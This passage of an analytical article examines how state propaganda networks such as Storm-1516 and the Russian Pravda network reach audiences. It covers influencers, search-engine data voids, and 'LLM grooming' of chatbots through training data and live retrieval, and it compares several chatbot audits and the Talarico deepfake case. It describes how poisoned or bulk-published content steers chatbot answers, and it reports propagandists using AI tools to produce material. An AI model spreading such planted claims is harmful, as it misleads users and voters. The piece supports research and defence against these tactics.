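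These results count against the idea that foreign propaganda gets lost among other content, but they support the argument about distribution. Storm-1516 relied mainly on paid influencers who already had large followings, and VIGINUM found no widespread use of bot networks. Interviewed for *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill said the influencers take a story into communities that "want to believe" it, which fits Simon and Altay's point about demand. The study doesn't compare AI-made stories with staged ones, so it can't show whether AI made any difference.

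Interest in a story faded within about two weeks, but Warren and colleagues found that Storm-1516 could sustain its effect on the conversation by releasing new stories. This suggests that cheap content would be most useful to an operation that already pays influencers, because it has an audience waiting for each story. In the invented example, ten times as many articles at 20 views each added only 18,000 views. At 200,000 views each, the same increase would add 180 million, although influencers could hardly post ten times as many stories without tiring their followers.

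### What remains unknown about opinion

Attention can matter even if nobody changes their mind. Warren and his co-authors argue that politicians watch what their supporters talk about, so a false story can affect policy by making a subject look important. JD Vance, then a senator, repeated the yacht story when he explained why he opposed more aid to Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). He already held that position, so the story probably gave him an extra argument rather than changing his mind. But he was a much more prominent speaker for the story than any influencer Storm-1516 paid.

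Earlier studies of foreign influence operations found no change in votes or political attitudes. Warren and his co-authors think such studies could miss an effect, because they compare people who saw the original posts with people who didn't. Someone in the unexposed group may have heard the same story from a friend or a politician, and the two groups would then look alike whether the story had influenced both or neither.

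In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) also treats the effect on public opinion as an open question, while accepting that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns. She reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to churn out articles. Propagandists evidently find the tools useful, but that doesn't show how many people they reach. A survey of the same people before and after a Storm-1516 story spread would be more helpful, provided it also recorded whether they had heard the story second-hand.

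## Can propaganda reach people through chatbots?

In July 2025, Amazon withdrew biographies that were apparently written by AI. Schafer expected few people to read books like these, but he worried that language models would be trained on them. If that happened, he told the Alliance for Securing Democracy's newsletter, "everything from chatbots to search engines" would become more likely to give false or misleading answers.

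The newsletter doesn't link the biographies to any foreign state, but the same reasoning applies to state propaganda. The argument from distribution holds only if an article with no readers has no effect. But a chatbot could repeat the article's claim to someone who asks a question, and that person may never see where it came from. Bulk publishing could then be effective even for an operation with no following.

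### Training data and live search

Propaganda can get into a chatbot's answers through training or live search. In training, a model becomes more likely to reproduce claims that appear often in the text it learns from. An article published today can't affect a model this way until developers train a new version, and one article among billions usually makes very little difference.

Live search, or retrieval, is much faster. When someone asks about a recent event, the chatbot typically searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds and writes an answer from them. A page can shape an answer within hours of being published, and a single page may be enough if the search finds nothing better.

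Schafer's comment was about training, and some of the best evidence for that route concerns governments that control their own country's media. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a *Nature* study in which researchers asked models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English. The answers were more positive in Chinese, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. This is probably because state-approved material makes up so much of the available text in those languages. A covert network that publishes in English competes with far more material from other sources.

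When a chatbot searches the web live, its exposure to propaganda depends mostly on how many reliable pages cover the topic. A question about a national election will bring up thousands of them, but a question about an invented scandal may bring up only the sites that invented it, since journalists don't usually write about things that never happened. This is called a data void, and search engines had the problem before chatbots did.

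### Chinese state media in search results

Schafer studied an earlier version of this problem, in search results. He was the second of five authors on *Winning the Web* (Brandt, Schafer and colleagues, 2022), which was published that May, six months before ChatGPT came out. The team recorded the top results for 12 search terms every day for 120 days on Google, Bing, their news searches, and YouTube. Seven terms concerned Xinjiang, the region where China has interned Uyghurs on a mass scale, and five concerned the origins of COVID-19.

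Chinese state media supplied 16% of about 70,000 results. In searches for "Xinjiang" alone, at least one state outlet appeared in the top ten news results on 106 of the 120 days, and in YouTube's top ten on 118. The researchers had picked terms that matter to Beijing, so these rates are weak evidence about searches in general. The researchers also didn't measure how many people clicked.

Two of the COVID-19 terms show how voids work. "EVALI virologist" comes from a Chinese conspiracy theory that links a lung injury caused by vaping to biological research in the United States. Hardly anyone else used the phrase, and state media appeared in the top results of ordinary web searches on 111 days. "Unit 731" was a Japanese biological weapons unit in the Second World War, with a long documented history. Ordinary web searches for it never returned state media, but news searches returned it every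 day. Brandt and colleagues attribute the difference to news search's preference for recent articles, which Chinese outlets kept publishing.

Schafer gave the same explanation for Xinjiang in a Wall Street Journal interview that the Alliance for Securing Democracy excerpted. "Western media and think tanks aren't producing content every day about Xinjiang," he said, while Chinese state media were. A subject can therefore have plenty of good material overall but little or none from the past week, which is a problem for any chatbot that searches for recent articles.

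Search engines show the outlet's name beside each link, but the name doesn't always reveal an article's origin. The Helsinki Times, a Finnish news site, republishes articles from the state-owned China Daily, and it appeared in web results for "Xinjiang debunked" on 119 of the 120 days. A chatbot can make the origin even harder to see by combining several pages into one answer.

### The Pravda network

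The main suspect for deliberate LLM grooming is the Pravda network, a group of Russian websites unrelated to the old Communist Party newspaper. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (full text reposted by the AI Incident Database), Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for NewsGuard that the network began in April 2022 and had grown to about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. VIGINUM traced its administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

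The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year, but almost nobody read them. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT's website, and the network's X accounts averaged 23 followers. The nonprofit concluded that the likely audience was machines and named the tactic LLM grooming.

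The numbers make that a reasonable guess but don't prove it, since contractors might also want to report 3.6 million articles to justify a budget. The most quoted statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow, who told a roundtable there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan is associated with a different set of sites, CopyCop, so his remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow but doesn't establish why TigerWeb built its network.

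The sites can also reach chatbots indirectly through Wikipedia, which developers use heavily in training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia pages cited the sites. The network has kept growing, and in 2026 NewsGuard put it at nearly 300 sites, according to Decode39.

Schafer has no recorded comment on the network. His former organisation, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, describes it in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, but the entry puts too much weight on training, because NewsGuard's report is largely about material that chatbots find by searching.

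### Four tests with very different results

Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. For each claim, they asked each chatbot a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a question written as if by a user trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest did neither. The 33.55% includes answers that repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. Fifty-six answers, about 12%, linked to Pravda articles that spread false claims.

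A third of the questions came from the imaginary propagandist, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get a false answer. NewsGuard didn't publish a separate rate for the neutral questions. It also has a commercial interest in the subject. Four days after the audit, NewsGuard (2025) launched a service to protect AI models from foreign influence operations.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues soon retested the claim in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its coding scheme, and for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. On one day in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Britain and Switzerland, with four runs in each place. Five questions came from NewsGuard, five copied narrow claims that appeared only in Pravda stories,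 and three were about well-known falsehoods, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine.

Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim. Citing a Pravda site was another kind of failure. Thirty-four answers (8%) did this, but only four of them used the link to support the falsehood. No answer to a question about a well-known falsehood cited a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain this pattern better than grooming, because successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions.

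Their result is good evidence that the flood of articles hadn't changed what chatbots said about major topics. It's weaker evidence against grooming through live search, because that would work by filling voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies nearly everything. But copying everything takes very little effort, and it fills the voids on obscure subjects too.

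The third test instead examined which sources chatbots cite. Siskind (2026) reported it in *AI-Amplified Narratives*, a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. In October and November 2025, her team put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some questions were neutral and others favoured one side, and all ended with an instruction to cite sources. State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the answers.

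An entirely accurate answer could still count towards the 57%. The total also depends heavily on Al Jazeera, which the Qatari government largely funds and which Siskind classes as state-aligned propaganda. Many people would object to grouping it with a network of fake news portals. The narrower finding on Russia is more useful here. The chatbots cited Pravda or the state news agency TASS in answering 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine.

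Siskind's explanation, which doesn't require grooming, is that many good newspapers charge readers or block AI companies' software, while state media are free and open to it. She cites a survey in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. A search engine can list a newspaper article that it can't fully read, but a chatbot needs the text to summarise it. Publishers protecting their work may therefore create voids on subjects they cover well.

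The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which studies disinformation in online media, deliberately looked for data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims, and 70% of Claude's and 71% of Mistral's repeated the claim.

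One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral answered yes without a caveat, citing the ministry. When the researchers asked Mistral the question eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

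GDI counted Claude's careful answer as a repetition. Among the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's, far below the headline repetition rate of about 70%.

The Volnoye claim also doesn't look like grooming. Armies have long announced victories, and Russian state media would have reported this one even if chatbots didn't exist. The test shows that Russian material can fill an information void, but not whether anyone published it with chatbots in mind.

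### Why the rates differ

The four headline figures, 33%, 5%, 57% and about 70%, mostly reflect different questions and different definitions of failure. GDI chose the topics where chatbots were most likely to do badly, while Alyukov and colleagues included famous falsehoods with plenty of rebuttals online. Siskind counted links regardless of the answer's content. The models also changed during the roughly 19 months between the first and last reports, so the figures can't show whether chatbots have become better or worse.

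In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier audits for using few questions, choosing them opaquely and not allowing for variation between answers. Their May 2026 automated test of five models found much lower rates of propaganda than those audits had suggested. Propaganda was particularly rare when the questions resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

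In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard compared six popular chatbots with search engines like Google, which people would otherwise use. They asked 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed that the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary results. Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time, while Google's usually succeeded.

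A chatbot's answer can do harm without endorsing a falsehood if it treats the falsehood as a credible position. Of the Pravda citations that Alyukov and colleagues examined, four supported a falsehood, and about a third of the rest presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". After a 2026 test of five models, Carl Miller of the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media told Euronews (2026) that they treated lurid Russian inventions, including one about Ukraine turning dead soldiers into meat products, as "legitimate parts of a debate".

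In March 2026 Siskind asked Bodnar, of ISD, whether Russian strategy or data voids were responsible, and Bodnar said both (FDD, *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools*, 2026). In ISD's test of four chatbots, about one in five questions about the war in Ukraine led to citations of Russian state media, and the share rose as the questions became more slanted. Bodnar also said that, as far as he knew, no CopyCop site had appeared in chatbot results, even though the sites publish an enormous amount. NewsGuard had reported in 2024 that chatbots cited Dougan's fake local news sites, so the record is mixed, but publishing in bulk doesn't guarantee that chatbots will cite a site.

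Bodnar recommended ranking known propaganda sites lower and labelling them. GDI tested a stronger measure by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, although the sample was too small to be conclusive. If a claim has spread to enough other websites, a chatbot can still repeat it after the original source is excluded.

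### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting in the midterms began in Texas, an online video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexually assaulting a former pupil. The real former student denied it and called the videos fake, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). Graphika and other researchers linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516.

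Brandt, who led the 2022 search study with Schafer, described what followed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The next morning NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter.

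The speed suggests the chatbots were using live search, since developers could hardly have retrained three products overnight. Few reliable articles about the accusation existed yet, and that void would start to close once journalists had checked the story. Brandt says it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots, and it may simply have benefited from them. The same group had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024.

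She concludes that AI is "a distribution method" as well as a way to make content. The case supports her in principle, but its scale is unknown because nobody has reported how many people asked the question or saw those answers. The video had also reached a large audience on X without a chatbot's help, unlike the unread books that worried Schafer.

The chatbots may have mattered more to people who had already seen the video and wanted to check it. Some of those who searched for the Zelensky stories were presumably also checking claims they had already seen. A Texas voter who looked up the accusation that morning could have found Google's AI repeating it.
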